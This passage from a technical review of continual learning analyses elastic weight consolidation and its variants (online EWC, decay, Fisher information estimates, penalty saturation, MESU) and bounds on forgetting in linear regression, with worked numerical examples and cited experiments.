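This is the running mean of all the optima so far, so the order of the tasks doesn't affect the final result. Under exact accumulation, task t moves the weight 1/t of the way to that task's optimum, so it moves half the way at the second task, a tenth at the tenth and a fiftieth at the fiftieth. A rolling anchor of constant strength λ = 9 would move it a tenth of the way every time. If curvatures differ, the result is a mean weighted by curvature.

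A running mean can still end up far from the original model. Suppose the original training counts as one task with its optimum at 0, and 49 later cycles all have their optimum at 1. The weight ends at 0.98, which is the best compromise among fifty equally important tasks. To keep it near 0, the developer has to count the original training as more than one task. If it counts as 1,000 tasks, the weight ends at 0.047. The Bayesian derivation does this automatically through Nₜ, since the original training usually has far more data than any later cycle, but using the same λ for every task removes this protection.

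### Huszár's objection to separate penalties

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to the solutions of both earlier tasks, A and B. In their experiments on Atari games, they added a penalty for each game, centred on the network's weights when it switched games. Huszár objected that this counts early data more than once. The weights after task B already reflect the penalty for A, so a penalty around them protects both tasks, and adding another around A's weights protects A a second time.

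In the example, the separate penalties are centred at 0 and 0.5. Their sum is centred at 0.25, but the correct centre is 0.5. If a third task has its optimum at 1, the weight ends at 0.5 instead of 0.67.

The bias gets worse over a long sequence. With separate penalties of equal strength, θₜ is the average of cₜ and all earlier checkpoints, and c₁ has affected all of those checkpoints. After T tasks, task t contributes a share of 1/(t(t + 1)) to the final weight, except for the latest task, which contributes 1/T. The first task's share is therefore 50% after two tasks and still 50% after fifty, when it should be 2%. If all 49 later tasks had their optimum at 1, the weight would stay at 0.5 throughout.

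The number of penalties is a smaller problem. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) criticize the original formulation because the number of terms grows with the number of tasks. But a sum of quadratics is itself a quadratic, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues pointed out, so the terms can be merged into one and storage stays constant. The merged penalty is still centred in the wrong place.

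Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to Huszár*, answered that the penalty is empirically valid. Both sides may be right, because this reply defends the method's results while Huszár disputes its derivation. Huszár (2018), in *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation*, also calls EWC remarkably effective. In his earlier note, he explains that good results could hide the bias, because a developer who tunes the λₜ automatically can end up giving later tasks more weight. In the example, weighting the second penalty four times as heavily as the first moves the combined centre from 0.25 to 0.4. The Atari experiments used such a search to set the penalty's strength, although apparently with a single scaling factor. They also used only ten games and returned to earlier ones, so they provide little evidence about the bias in a long sequence without repeats.

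Developers who want a separate penalty for each task can use Huszár's corrected version, which places each centre so that the penalties add up to the correct total. For task B the centre becomes (2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0)/1 = 1, which is B's own optimum. Developers can then estimate how the model's loss on each old task changes over time. They can also drop one task's penalty and retrain on its data without counting the data twice.

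### Online EWC and decay

Schwarz and colleagues adopted Huszár's single penalty in 2018 under the name online EWC. Pomponi, Scardapane and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization*, give its update rule as

F̃ₜ = Fₜ + γF̃ₜ₋₁

where F̃ is the stored sum and γ is between 0 and 1. The penalty is always centred on the latest weights. At γ = 1 this is the full sum, and at γ = 0 it is a rolling anchor weighted by the last task's Fisher information.

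Values of γ between 0 and 1 limit the stiffness. If every task adds 1, the sum approaches 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. Near that limit, the penalty acts like a rolling anchor with λ = 10. Each new task then closes about an eleventh of the gap, and each older task's share halves roughly every seven tasks.

| Version (equal curvatures and strengths) | First task's share after 10 tasks | First task's share after 50 tasks | Latest task's share after 50 tasks |
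|---|---|---|---|
| One penalty, full sum | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Separate penalties | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| Online EWC, γ = 0.9 | 7.5% | 0.1% | 9.1% |

If the original model is the first task, decay gradually removes the penalty that protects it. A developer could prevent this by decaying only the later tasks' Fisher values and keeping the original ones at full strength. This would slow the drift but would not pull the model back to θ₀, because the penalty's centre would still move with each checkpoint.

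### Interactions between weights

Real losses are not quadratic, and the stored sum only estimates their curvature. Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix F causes errors when a task depends on combinations of weights.

Suppose a task only requires two weights to sum to 1, with loss ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)². Starting from a solution, raising both weights by d increases the loss by 2d², while raising one and lowering the other by d leaves it unchanged. The diagonal penalty is d² in both cases, so it is too small for the first change and unnecessary for the second. If a task depends on the sum of 100 weights and all of them rise by the same amount, the diagonal penalty is a hundredth of the actual increase in loss.

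Neither error averages out over similar tasks. After fifty tasks that each constrain the same sum, the full matrix still adds no penalty for raising one weight by d and lowering the other by d, but the diagonal penalty for that harmless change has grown to 50d². Variants of EWC that keep the interactions between weights within each layer perform substantially better than diagonal ones, particularly over long sequences of tasks. They need more storage, and they still ignore interactions between layers.

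### Fisher values from weights left behind

EWC computes each task's Fisher information once, at the weights where training on that task ended. Later cycles move the weights, but the stored Fisher values stay the same.

The one-weight yes/no model shows how large the error can be. Suppose training on a task ends at θ = 4.6, where the Fisher information is about 0.01. If later cycles bring the weight to 0, the penalty computed from the stored Fisher value implies a divergence of 0.10 nats, but the actual KL(old ‖ new) is 0.64 nats, about six times as large.

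The single penalty hides this problem because its centre moves each cycle. After fifty cycles, the stored sum uses F₁ as the curvature of the first task at θ₅₀. The stored numbers don't record how far the weights have moved since the developer computed F₁. In the derivation, the sum of the latest loss and the approximated old losses has zero slope at the new centre. The true old losses may have a combined slope there, but the recentred penalty ignores it, and the next cycle builds a further approximation on this one.

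Near-perfect predictions justify replacing curvature with Fisher information, but they also become harder to achieve when tasks conflict. In the two-task example, the weight of 0.5 is not optimal for either task.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, adds that averaging over inputs can hide a weight's importance to abilities that only a few inputs depend on. If only 1% of prompts are sensitive to a weight, its average importance is 1% of its importance for those prompts. A rarely used ability may therefore have little protection even right after training. Wiest suggests recomputing importance as training continues, or storing separate estimates for different kinds of input. Recomputing requires old inputs, which EWC was designed to do without.

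### Several quantities called Fisher information

Even at the right weights, developers compute F in different ways. The definition averages over outputs drawn from the model itself. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found that most papers on EWC don't describe their method, and compared five options:

- the exact average over all possible classes, for every training example;
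- the same average for only 500 examples;
- one class per example, sampled from the model;
- the correct class for each example, known as the empirical Fisher;
- the empirical Fisher with gradients summed over a batch before squaring.

The last method, which adds the slopes from different examples before squaring, is probably the most common because popular software libraries use it. It can badly underestimate a weight's importance. If two examples have slopes of +1 and −1 for some weight, the slopes cancel and the estimate is zero, even though the weight matters to both examples. Squaring each slope before adding avoids this.

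Van de Ven tested the options with online EWC on image benchmarks split into five tasks of two classes each, with 30 runs per option. On handwritten digits, all five options reached about 99% accuracy with their best λ, compared with 85.4% without EWC. The options differed more on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 84.9% | 972 seconds |
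| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 seconds |
| Sampled classes | 83.8% | 817 seconds |
| Empirical | 83.3% | 817 seconds |
| Empirical, batched | 83.4% | 667 seconds |
| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 seconds |

Each EWC figure has a standard error of around 0.7 points, so the advantage of the exact method is plausible but not firmly established. The effect on λ is clearer, since the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one on the digits. A value copied from another paper may therefore be useless. Van de Ven recommends exact computation on fewer examples when time is short. But a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each position, and an exact average would need a separate gradient for each one, so sampling is more practical.

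### Well-learned examples and their importance

Wiest analyses another flaw in the empirical Fisher, which weights each example by the squared size of its error signal. Examples the model has learned well therefore contribute almost nothing, even though later training can still make the model forget them.

Wiest's "improved EWC" divides each example's contribution by that squared size. The resulting penalty measures how far the model's output moves away from the set of outputs with the same loss. For the yes/no model, with "yes" as the correct answer, the estimates are as follows:

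| Probability of the correct answer | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Wiest's version, undamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Computing the true Fisher reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the true Fisher also shrinks as the model becomes more confident. In practice, Wiest adds a small damping constant to the divisor, so examples with almost no error still lose their weight.

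Wiest demonstrated the flaw by training small networks to separate two classes after flipping 5% of the labels. The flipped examples accounted for 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher and 5.4% under the corrected version. A penalty built from the empirical Fisher would therefore have protected mainly what the network computed on the mislabelled examples.

The correction's benefit for accuracy is less consistent. On ImageNet-R, a benchmark of artistic renderings of objects, it improved final accuracy by 2.00 percentage points over ordinary EWC, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 3.07. Wiest chose λ on separate validation data and repeated the comparison with ten class orders, which makes this the strongest result in the paper. On TRACE, a set of language tasks, the two methods performed about equally well.

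In 2026, Liu and Chang proposed another correction, EWC-DR, which reverses the model's logits (its scores before they become probabilities) when estimating importance in classification. In Wiest's broader comparison, EWC-DR scored 56.9% on ImageNet-R, below ordinary EWC's 59.8%. On an image segmentation benchmark, it scored 30.8%, compared with 9.5% for ordinary EWC and 46.8% for Wiest's version. These figures come from the best configuration found for each method, so they are weaker evidence than the ImageNet-R test that used separate validation data.

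Synaptic intelligence measures a weight's importance without Fisher information. It divides the loss reduction attributed to the weight during training by the square of the distance the weight moved, plus a small constant. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses it as an alternative to online EWC, with the same kind of quadratic penalty. In the one-weight quadratic case, the importance is half the curvature when the constant is negligible, and λ can absorb the factor of two. But a weight that starts at its optimum doesn't move, so it gets zero importance even if the task depends on it. That could be a serious gap in fine-tuning, where the original model already has many of the weights a task needs.

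### Differences of scale between tasks

The sum also requires the importance values to be on a common scale. Suppose one developer averages a task's loss over the tokens in a ten-token answer and another sums it. The summed loss and its curvature are ten times as large, but the empirical Fisher is 100 times as large because it squares the gradients. If the first task's stored stiffness in the two-task example were 100 instead of 1, the second task would move the weight to about 0.01 instead of 0.5.

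A single λ can't correct a difference between tasks, so each task needs its own λₜ or a normalized importance estimate. Multiplying a task's whole loss by a constant doesn't affect Wiest's version, because the damping constant scales with the typical error signal. The developer still has to decide how much each task should matter.

An error that scales every task's stored stiffness by the same factor is easier to correct with λ, but its effect grows with the number of tasks. In the running-mean example, if every stored stiffness is twice what it should be, the first task's share is 41% after five tasks instead of 20%, and 13% after fifty instead of 2%. If every stored stiffness is half what it should be, the shares are 6.7% and 0.08%. A λ that gives acceptable results on a five-task benchmark may therefore protect the original model far too much or far too little after fifty cycles.

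## When the accumulated penalty becomes too stiff

An accumulated penalty grows stiffer with each task. This protects what the model has learned over a few tasks, but over a hundred it can lead to saturation, where new tasks hardly move the weights. Some researchers call this catastrophic remembering.

### Smaller steps with every task

Suppose that the new task's loss has curvature h in some weight, and that each earlier task has added s to the penalty's stiffness there. Training on task t then moves the weight by a fraction

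h / (h + (t − 1)s)

of the distance to the new optimum. If h and s are equal, the fraction is 1/t, which gives the running mean from the previous section. For other values it also shrinks roughly as 1/t in the long run, but s determines how soon. With s ten times as large as h, the fraction is 9% at the second task, 1.1% at the tenth and 0.2% at the fiftieth.

Shrinking steps can be useful because they let equally important tasks count equally. They also slow drift. Under a constant gradient g, a rolling anchor with constant stiffness λ lets the weight drift by Tg/λ over T cycles. If the stiffness instead starts at s and grows by s per cycle, the drift is (g/s)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), or about 4.5g/s after 50 cycles and 5.2g/s after 100. The drift never stops completely, but the second 50 cycles add only 0.7g/s.

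The accumulated penalty does the most harm on weights that matter a great deal to one task and little to the rest. The summed stiffness never falls, so a single task can hold a weight in place permanently. If an early task adds 100 to a weight's stiffness, a later task with curvature 1 can move that weight at most 1% of the way to its own optimum. A large network has many unused weights at first, but they can run out. If each task makes a random 5% of the weights this stiff, 60% are still free after ten tasks, 8% after fifty and 0.6% after a hundred. Related tasks tend to rely on the same weights, so in practice the free weights should last longer.

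*Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues, 2025) derives the same law for a network in which each weight has a mean and a variance instead of a single value. Each weight's variance acts as its learning rate. If the network never forgets, the variance shrinks as 1/(Ht), where H is the curvature of the loss and t is the training time.

### Overshooting the old weights

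The formula above assumes that training finds the exact minimum. But gradient descent takes finite steps, and Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018) describe how a stiff penalty can make them unstable in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*. With step size η, the penalty changes a weight by −ηλF(θ − θ*) in each step, where θ* is the old value and F is the accumulated Fisher information. Leaving aside the task's own gradient, each step multiplies θ − θ* by 1 − ηλF. If ηλF is below 1, the weight approaches θ* without passing it. If ηλF is between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots θ* but lands closer than before. If ηλF is above 2, the weight lands farther away with every step.

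For example, let η be 0.01 and let each task add 10 to λF:

| Tasks so far | ηλF | Distance multiplied by | A displacement of 0.001 after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | practically 0 |
| 15 | 1.5 | −0.5 | practically 0 |
| 19 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.00000003 |
| 21 | 2.1 | −1.1 | 14 |

The failure is sudden. Training works normally for nineteen tasks, and two tasks later the weight diverges. A single diverging weight can ruin the whole network's outputs. The task's curvature adds to the penalty's, so the real threshold is slightly lower.

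After each batch of classes, Maltoni and Lomonaco divide the summed Fisher values by the number of batches so far and clip the results at a maximum, max_F. Any λ up to 1/(η · max_F), where η is the step size, is then safe from overshooting. They also considered choosing λ to suit the largest Fisher value, but nobody knows that value in advance, and a λ that small would leave weights of middling importance with too little protection. They tested the clipping on photographs of 50 objects, which the network learned in nine batches, with max_F set to 0.001. With a step size of 0.001, that would allow a λ of up to a million. After three batches, the cap affected only about one weight in a thousand. Without modifications of this kind, EWC and the two other methods they tried either failed to learn consistently or forgot too much.

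The instability comes from the optimizer, so a developer can remove it without changing the penalty, although stiff weights still can't learn. One method is to solve for the penalty exactly after each gradient step, which multiplies the distance by 1/(1 + ηλF), a factor that is always between 0 and 1. The Adam optimizer also keeps the steps from growing with the stiffness, because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size.

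### Early errors that stay

EWC estimates each task's importance values once, and they stay in a plain sum permanently. Suppose the first task's estimate for some weight is 100 when it should be 1, perhaps because mislabelled examples dominate it, as they did in Wiest's experiment. If 49 later tasks each add an accurate 1, the sum is 149 instead of 50. The next task then moves the weight 0.7% of the way to that task's optimum instead of 2%.

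An importance estimate that is too low makes the penalty hold the weight near the wrong value. Suppose task A has its optimum at 0 with curvature 1, but its stored importance is only 0.01. Training on task B, which has its optimum at 1, moves the weight to 0.99 and adds an accurate importance of 1 around that point. Even if every later task has its optimum at 0, the weight takes nine tasks to fall to 0.1 and 99 to fall to 0.01. A rolling anchor with λ = 1 would bring it below 0.01 in seven.

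Stored values can also become wrong when the developer changes what the weights represent. Zhang and colleagues point out that this happens when a developer merges a LoRA addition into the model and starts a new one. Their implementation applies each old importance value to the number now in the same row and column, although changing that number may affect the model quite differently. It also keeps the old reference values, so the penalty pulls the new addition towards a copy of the one already merged. Translating the penalty correctly would create interactions between weights, which a diagonal penalty can't store.

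### A hundred kitchens

In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026) compared EWC with online EWC on sequences of up to 100 tasks. Each task is a new, randomly generated kitchen in Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a kitchen laid out on a grid. The agents have to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. On Level 1, the kitchens are six or seven tiles wide and high, and walls and kitchen equipment fill about 15% of the interior. Higher levels are larger and more cluttered, and on Level 3 the agents often have to pass ingredients across counters. The score is the number of soups delivered divided by an estimate of how many a single agent could deliver working optimally, so a score above 1 means the agents benefit from working together.

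The agents trained on each kitchen for 100 million steps, using a version of PPO in which each agent learns independently. They had no access to earlier kitchens. The standard network has two hidden layers of 128 units, which all tasks share, and a separate output layer for each task. The penalty applies only to the shared layers. EWC and online EWC used the same λ, and online EWC had a decay factor of 0.9. A sequence of 100 tasks took about four hours on one GPU.

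The table gives scores at the end of training, averaged over all the kitchens in a Level 1 sequence. The stiffness columns give the penalty's calculated strength during the last task, assuming that each earlier task adds 1.

| Tasks | EWC score | Online EWC score | EWC stiffness | Online EWC stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 9 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 19 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 1.45 | 99 | 10 |

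After 10 kitchen tasks, the methods perform about equally well, but after 100, EWC has lost most of its average score. The later tasks probably added little to its total score, which is the average multiplied by the number of tasks. That total is 16 for 10 tasks, 20 for 20 and 23 for 100. These totals come from separate runs, but if they are comparable, the last 80 tasks added only about 0.04 each.

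The same pattern appears over a 100-task sequence on Level 2, where EWC's average performance levels off at around 20 tasks while online EWC's keeps rising throughout.

Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the shared layers. The network can use many of the same features across small kitchens, so holding those features in place does little harm at first. But the penalty grows with every task until it effectively freezes the shared layers, and a new output layer can't make up for features that don't suit the new kitchen. Larger kitchens need bigger changes to the features, which fits the results on Level 3, where EWC scored 0.62 after 20 tasks and online EWC scored 1.13. The researchers add that importance estimates are noisier on Level 3, so a single outdated estimate can misdirect the penalty. In their standard settings, they computed each estimate from only five episodes of the game.

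Their account is plausible, but the methods they compare differ in two ways. Their EWC uses the original separate penalties, each centred on an old task's weights, while online EWC has a single penalty centred on the latest weights and also applies decay. A run with a single penalty and no decay would separate the two effects. At 20 tasks the stiffness differs only about twofold, which seems small for a gap between 1.00 and 1.61, so the separate centres may have contributed. A smaller λ might also have let EWC learn more kitchens before levelling off. On higher levels, EWC's forgetting increased over the 100 tasks, so frozen layers may not explain the whole decline.

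Even a stiff penalty didn't preserve all of the agents' behaviour. Tomilin and colleagues separately measured how differently the two agents acted in each kitchen, as an indicator of how they divided the work. On Level 1, EWC had a forgetting score of 0.01 for soups delivered but 0.58 for the difference in behaviour. For online EWC, the scores were 0.06 and 0.28. Many divisions of labour deliver the same number of soups, so the agents could change roles without delivering fewer.

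Saturation isn't inevitable after 100 tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained some language models with a synaptic intelligence penalty whose importance values also add up without decay, and the strongest combinations still learned nearly all of each new task. However, those models got fresh LoRA matrices for every task, so the penalty didn't act on the same parameters throughout.

### Decay and the return of the rolling anchor

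With decay, online EWC's stored sum F̃ levels off at 1/(1 − γ) if every task adds 1. Suppose the penalty also multiplies the stored sum by γ, so that its stiffness during task t is γF̃ₜ₋₁, which approaches γ/(1 − γ). For a task with curvature 1, the step towards the new optimum settles at

1 / (1 + γ/(1 − γ)) = 1 − γ

which gives θₜ = γθₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ)cₜ. This is the recursion for a rolling anchor, with γ in place of ρ. At γ = 0.9, the penalty ends up equivalent to a rolling anchor with λ = 9, the strength used in the earlier one-weight examples. Each new task multiplies the influence of every older one by γ, so old tasks fade geometrically.

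| Step towards the new optimum | Task 2 | Task 10 | Task 50 | Task 100 | Tasks until an old task's influence halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sum | 50% | 10% | 2% | 1% | grows with the sequence |
| γ = 0.99 | 50% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 69 |
| γ = 0.9 | 53% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 7 |

The sequence therefore behaves like a running mean at first and like a rolling anchor after roughly 1/(1 − γ) tasks. A developer who knows how many cycles to expect can choose γ to delay this change, but it eventually happens for any γ below 1.

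Tomilin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues define the penalty without the extra γ, using F̃ₜ₋₁ itself. The step then settles at (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 9.1% instead of 10% at γ = 0.9. Zhang and colleagues argue that multiplying by γ again would discount earlier tasks twice. In the one-weight model, however, the version with γ is more consistent, because the curvature of the whole objective, γF̃ₜ₋₁ + Fₜ, exactly equals the next stored sum. The two versions differ little when γ is close to 1.

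The one-weight model can overestimate how much old tasks are forgotten. At γ = 0.9, it gives the first of twenty tasks only about 2% of the influence on the final weight, but online EWC showed almost no forgetting over twenty Level 1 kitchens. A task can lose nearly all its influence without harm if later tasks need similar features, and the separate output layers also protected the old kitchens. Neither would protect an ability that later tasks don't use.

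### Averaging, clipping and normalizing

Maltoni and Lomonaco divide the Fisher sum by the number of tasks, which stops the stiffness from growing. If every task has the same Fisher value F, the stiffness stays at λF however long the sequence is, and the penalty is again a rolling anchor. Unlike decay, this method counts all tasks equally when determining which weights are important.

Averaging also weakens the protection of a weight that only one task needs. Maltoni and Lomonaco acknowledge this and suggest setting the cap low enough that such a weight still reaches it. This works for a while. With a cap of 0.001, a weight that has a Fisher value of 0.02 in the first batch and zero afterwards stays at the cap for 20 batches, but by the fiftieth its averaged value has fallen to 0.0004. Their test had only nine batches, too few to show this.

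An exponential moving average replaces the stored value with γF̃ₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ)Fₜ. In the long run this equals the decayed sum multiplied by 1 − γ, so with a larger λ it gives the same penalty. Changing γ changes how quickly old tasks fade from the penalty but not the penalty's typical strength, so the developer doesn't have to retune λ. For a given γ, old tasks fade as quickly as they do with the decayed sum.

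Clipping a sum without averaging it, as Maltoni and Lomonaco do for synaptic intelligence, has a different drawback. Suppose one weight reaches a cap of 0.001 in the first task, and another gains 0.00005 in every task. After 20 tasks both are at the cap, and the penalty weights them equally. In a long enough sequence, nearly every weight that the tasks use would reach the cap. The penalty would then be close to the unweighted squared distance, which left the network unable to learn a second task properly in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' digit experiment.

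Normalization deals with differences in scale between tasks. Zhang and colleagues multiply each task's Fisher values by a constant so that their mean equals the first task's mean. This prevents one task from dominating the sum, but it doesn't slow the sum's growth. Without decay, which they didn't use, the mean stiffness after 100 tasks is 100 times the first task's mean. Normalization also discards information, since a task's values may be larger because the model's outputs on that task depend more strongly on the weights. And if the model already answers a task almost perfectly, the raw values for that task are tiny, so rescaling them can magnify noise.

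### Deliberate forgetting in Bayesian networks

Bonnet and colleagues build forgetting into the learning rule of a Bayesian network. Their method, called MESU, aims to keep only what the last N batches of data imply about the weights. For a weight with mean μ and variance σ², the update after each batch is

Δμ = −σ² ∂C/∂μ + (σ²/(Nσ₀²))(μ₀ − μ)

Here C is the loss averaged over random samples of the weights, and μ₀ and σ₀² are the mean and variance before any training. The first term fits the weight to the new batch, and the second pulls it back towards its initial mean. A similar rule raises the variance towards σ₀² as the network forgets old evidence. The variance settles at 1/(NH + 1/σ₀²) instead of shrinking to zero. If H = σ₀ = 1 and N = 100, this is about 0.01, whereas without forgetting, the variance would fall to about 0.0001 after 10,000 batches.

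Subtracting exactly what the oldest batch contributed would require keeping its data. Bonnet and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every batch in memory contributed equally and removing 1/N of the accumulated evidence each time. Each batch's influence therefore fades geometrically instead of ending abruptly, much like in online EWC with γ = 1 − 1/N.

The pull towards μ₀ gradually returns a weight to its initial mean once recent data no longer constrain it, whereas under online EWC the weight would stay where the last relevant task left it. If a developer set μ₀ to the original model's weights, changes that no recent batch supports would fade. However, the pull does little against a push that recurs in every batch. For example, with the values above and an optimum that is always at 1, a weight with μ₀ = 0 ends at 0.99.

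Bonnet and colleagues tested MESU on 200 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with its pixels scrambled differently, using a network with only 50 hidden units. FOO-VB Diagonal, an earlier Bayesian method without a forgetting mechanism, gradually lost its ability to learn, and its accuracy on new tasks fell to around 70%. MESU kept more of that ability. On the tasks within its memory window it reached 91.4%, compared with 88.5% for online EWC and 87.0% for synaptic intelligence, although those two methods were given the start of each task and MESU was not. A network this small may be unable to retain 200 tasks under any method, so a larger one would probably saturate later than this test suggests.

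More accurate estimates of importance don't necessarily prevent saturation. Bonnet and colleagues note that a version of FOO-VB that includes interactions between weights remembers old tasks better than the diagonal version but becomes even less able to learn new ones.

They also show that saturation doesn't require new tasks. When they trained FOO-VB on the same digits for 1,000 passes, it counted each pass as new evidence, and its variances collapsed. The network could then no longer recognize unfamiliar images as unfamiliar. EWC's sum has the same flaw if successive cycles use overlapping data, since it adds the full Fisher information again each time.

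MESU forgets old tasks by design, and it can't recover them without replay. It also needs a lot of computation for large networks, because both training and use require several random samples of all the weights.

### Telling stiffness from lost plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning without any penalty, as Tomilin and colleagues observed when they repeatedly trained agents on the same ten kitchens. Lowering λ or adding decay wouldn't help in that case, so it's worth finding out which problem a model has.

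The simplest test is to take a late checkpoint, remove the penalty and train it on a new task. If it learns as quickly as the original model does without a penalty, the stiffness of the penalty caused the slow learning. If it still learns slowly, the network itself has changed. Both can be true of the same model, and then removing the penalty helps only partly.

Varying λ provides a second check. Halving λ halves the stiffness that each task adds, so a plateau at 20 tasks should move to around 40. There is no reason to expect this shift if the loss of plasticity doesn't depend on the penalty.

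A developer can also look for signs of the cause during training. Under a stiff penalty, the task loss still has a large gradient when training stalls, but the penalty's gradient cancels it. In a network that has lost plasticity for other reasons, the penalty's gradient may be small while many units are nearly inactive. Tomilin and colleagues count a unit as dormant if its average activity is at most 1% of the average for its layer.

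The results from the 100 kitchens suggest that EWC stopped learning because its accumulated penalty became too stiff. Online EWC kept learning through equally long sequences with the same kind of network, so the length of training alone can't explain why EWC stopped. But the two methods changed the weights differently, and EWC's network might have lost plasticity during training. Training its final checkpoint on one more kitchen without the penalty would show whether the penalty or a loss of plasticity was responsible.

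## Bounds on forgetting without a penalty

Most proofs about forgetting over long sequences concern linear regression, often without a penalty. In that setting, forgetting can be nearly total if the tasks come in an unfavourable order. If they come in random order and one model can solve them all, forgetting falls towards zero as the sequence grows.

### Why each task is a projection

A linear model with weights θ predicts x·θ for an input x. Task t consists of a matrix Xₜ, whose rows are inputs, and a vector yₜ of correct answers. The weights that fit the task exactly form its solution set, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set.

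Training to convergence projects the weights onto this set because the gradient is perpendicular to it. The gradient of the squared loss, Xₜᵀ(Xₜθ − yₜ), is a combination of the rows of Xₜ. Each row is perpendicular to the set because moving along the set changes none of the predictions. Training therefore stops at the point in the set nearest to the starting weights.

Under joint realizability, some θ* solves every task, so all the solution sets pass through θ*. The cycle then reads

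θₜ − θ* = Pₜ(θₜ₋₁ − θ*)

where Pₜ is the projection for task t. Since the move is perpendicular to the set, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖θₜ − θ*‖² = ‖θₜ₋₁ − θ*‖² − ‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖²

A cycle that brings the weights closer to θ* can still take them further from the solution set of an earlier task, and then the model forgets some of that task. These papers define forgetting after T cycles as the latest model's average loss on all T tasks. Each task's loss was zero when its cycle ended, so this is also the average increase in loss since then.

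### Two lines and the angle between them

Suppose the model has two weights, and each of two tasks, A and B, has a single input of length 1. Each task's solution set is then a line, and the error on a task equals the distance from the weights to its line. The lines cross at θ* and form an angle φ.

Let the weights start on line A, at distance 1 from θ*. Training on B moves them onto line B, at distance cos φ from θ*. They are then cos φ sin φ away from line A, so the model has forgotten part of task A. Training on A again moves them back onto line A, at distance cos²φ from θ*, and the model forgets part of B. After n moves, the squared error on the previous task is cos²ⁿφ sin²φ.

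| Angle between the lines | After 1 move | After 10 moves | After 50 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.0075 | 0.0070 | 0.0052 |
| 15° | 0.063 | 0.033 | 0.0021 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.0005 | practically 0 |
| 85° | 0.0075 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, found this pattern for pairs of tasks in general. Intermediate angles cause the most forgetting when the model sees each task once, but small angles cause the most when the tasks repeat, so the most similar tasks interfere the longest. At 5°, each move brings the weights only slightly closer to θ*, and after fifty moves they are still 0.83 away. At 45°, the first move causes a lot of forgetting, but later moves quickly reverse it.

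The worst angle shrinks as the sequence grows, from 45° for one move to about 17° for ten and about 8° for fifty. The squared error at these angles is 0.25, 0.035 and 0.0073, respectively. For long sequences, it is close to 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. So even with two tasks, no guarantee that covers every angle can fall faster than 1/T.

### Tasks seen only once

Evron and colleagues prove that when each task appears only once and the order is arbitrary, some sequences cause the maximum possible forgetting, even though a single model could solve every task.

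This can happen when the lines form a fan, with the first at 0° and each later one rotated a further 1°, up to 90°. Each projection multiplies the distance from θ* by cos 1°, or 0.99985, so after ninety projections the weights are still 0.986 from θ*, but on a line perpendicular to the first. The squared error on the first task is 0.97 out of a possible 1, and the average over all the tasks is 0.49. If a thousand near-copies of the first task had come before the rotation, the average would be 0.93.

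Each cycle in this example moves the weights by less than 0.018. When a new task arrives, the squared error on it is only about 0.0003 before any training, so a developer who tested each checkpoint on the next task would see nothing wrong. Joint realizability doesn't prevent this ratchet effect.

### Cyclic and random orders

Forgetting must eventually fall if the sequence keeps returning to the same tasks. Let M be the number of different tasks and T the number of rounds, with one task trained per round. For three or more tasks repeated in a fixed cycle, Evron and colleagues showed that worst-case forgetting is at most of order M²/√T and also at most of order M²d/T, where d is the number of weights. They also showed that it can be as large as order M²/T. A later upper bound by Kong and colleagues is of order M³/T. These rates leave out constants and assume data and solutions of bounded size.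 If the constants are ignored, M²/√T for ten tasks drops below 1 only after 10,000 rounds, or a thousand passes through the list.

The factor M² comes from the angle between neighboring lines in the fan. If 90 lines lie 2° apart, covering the half-circle, and the weights move through them in order repeatedly, each cycle turns the weights by only 2° and shrinks their squared distance from θ* by about 0.1%. After ten full passes, or 900 cycles, a third of the original squared distance remains. With M lines, the angle is 180°/M, and the fraction of squared distance removed per cycle is proportional to the square of that angle, so the number of cycles needed for a given reduction grows as M².

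If the same lines come in random order, the angle between one line and the next is usually large, and the expected squared distance halves each cycle. After ten cycles, it is about 0.1% of its starting value.

For tasks drawn at random with replacement, Evron and colleagues proved that expected forgetting after T cycles is at most of order (d − r̄)/T, where d is the number of weights and r̄ is the average number of independent examples per task. The bound no longer depends on the number of different tasks. For a model with a billion weights and small tasks, it would only become informative after about a billion cycles.

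### A whole task as one step

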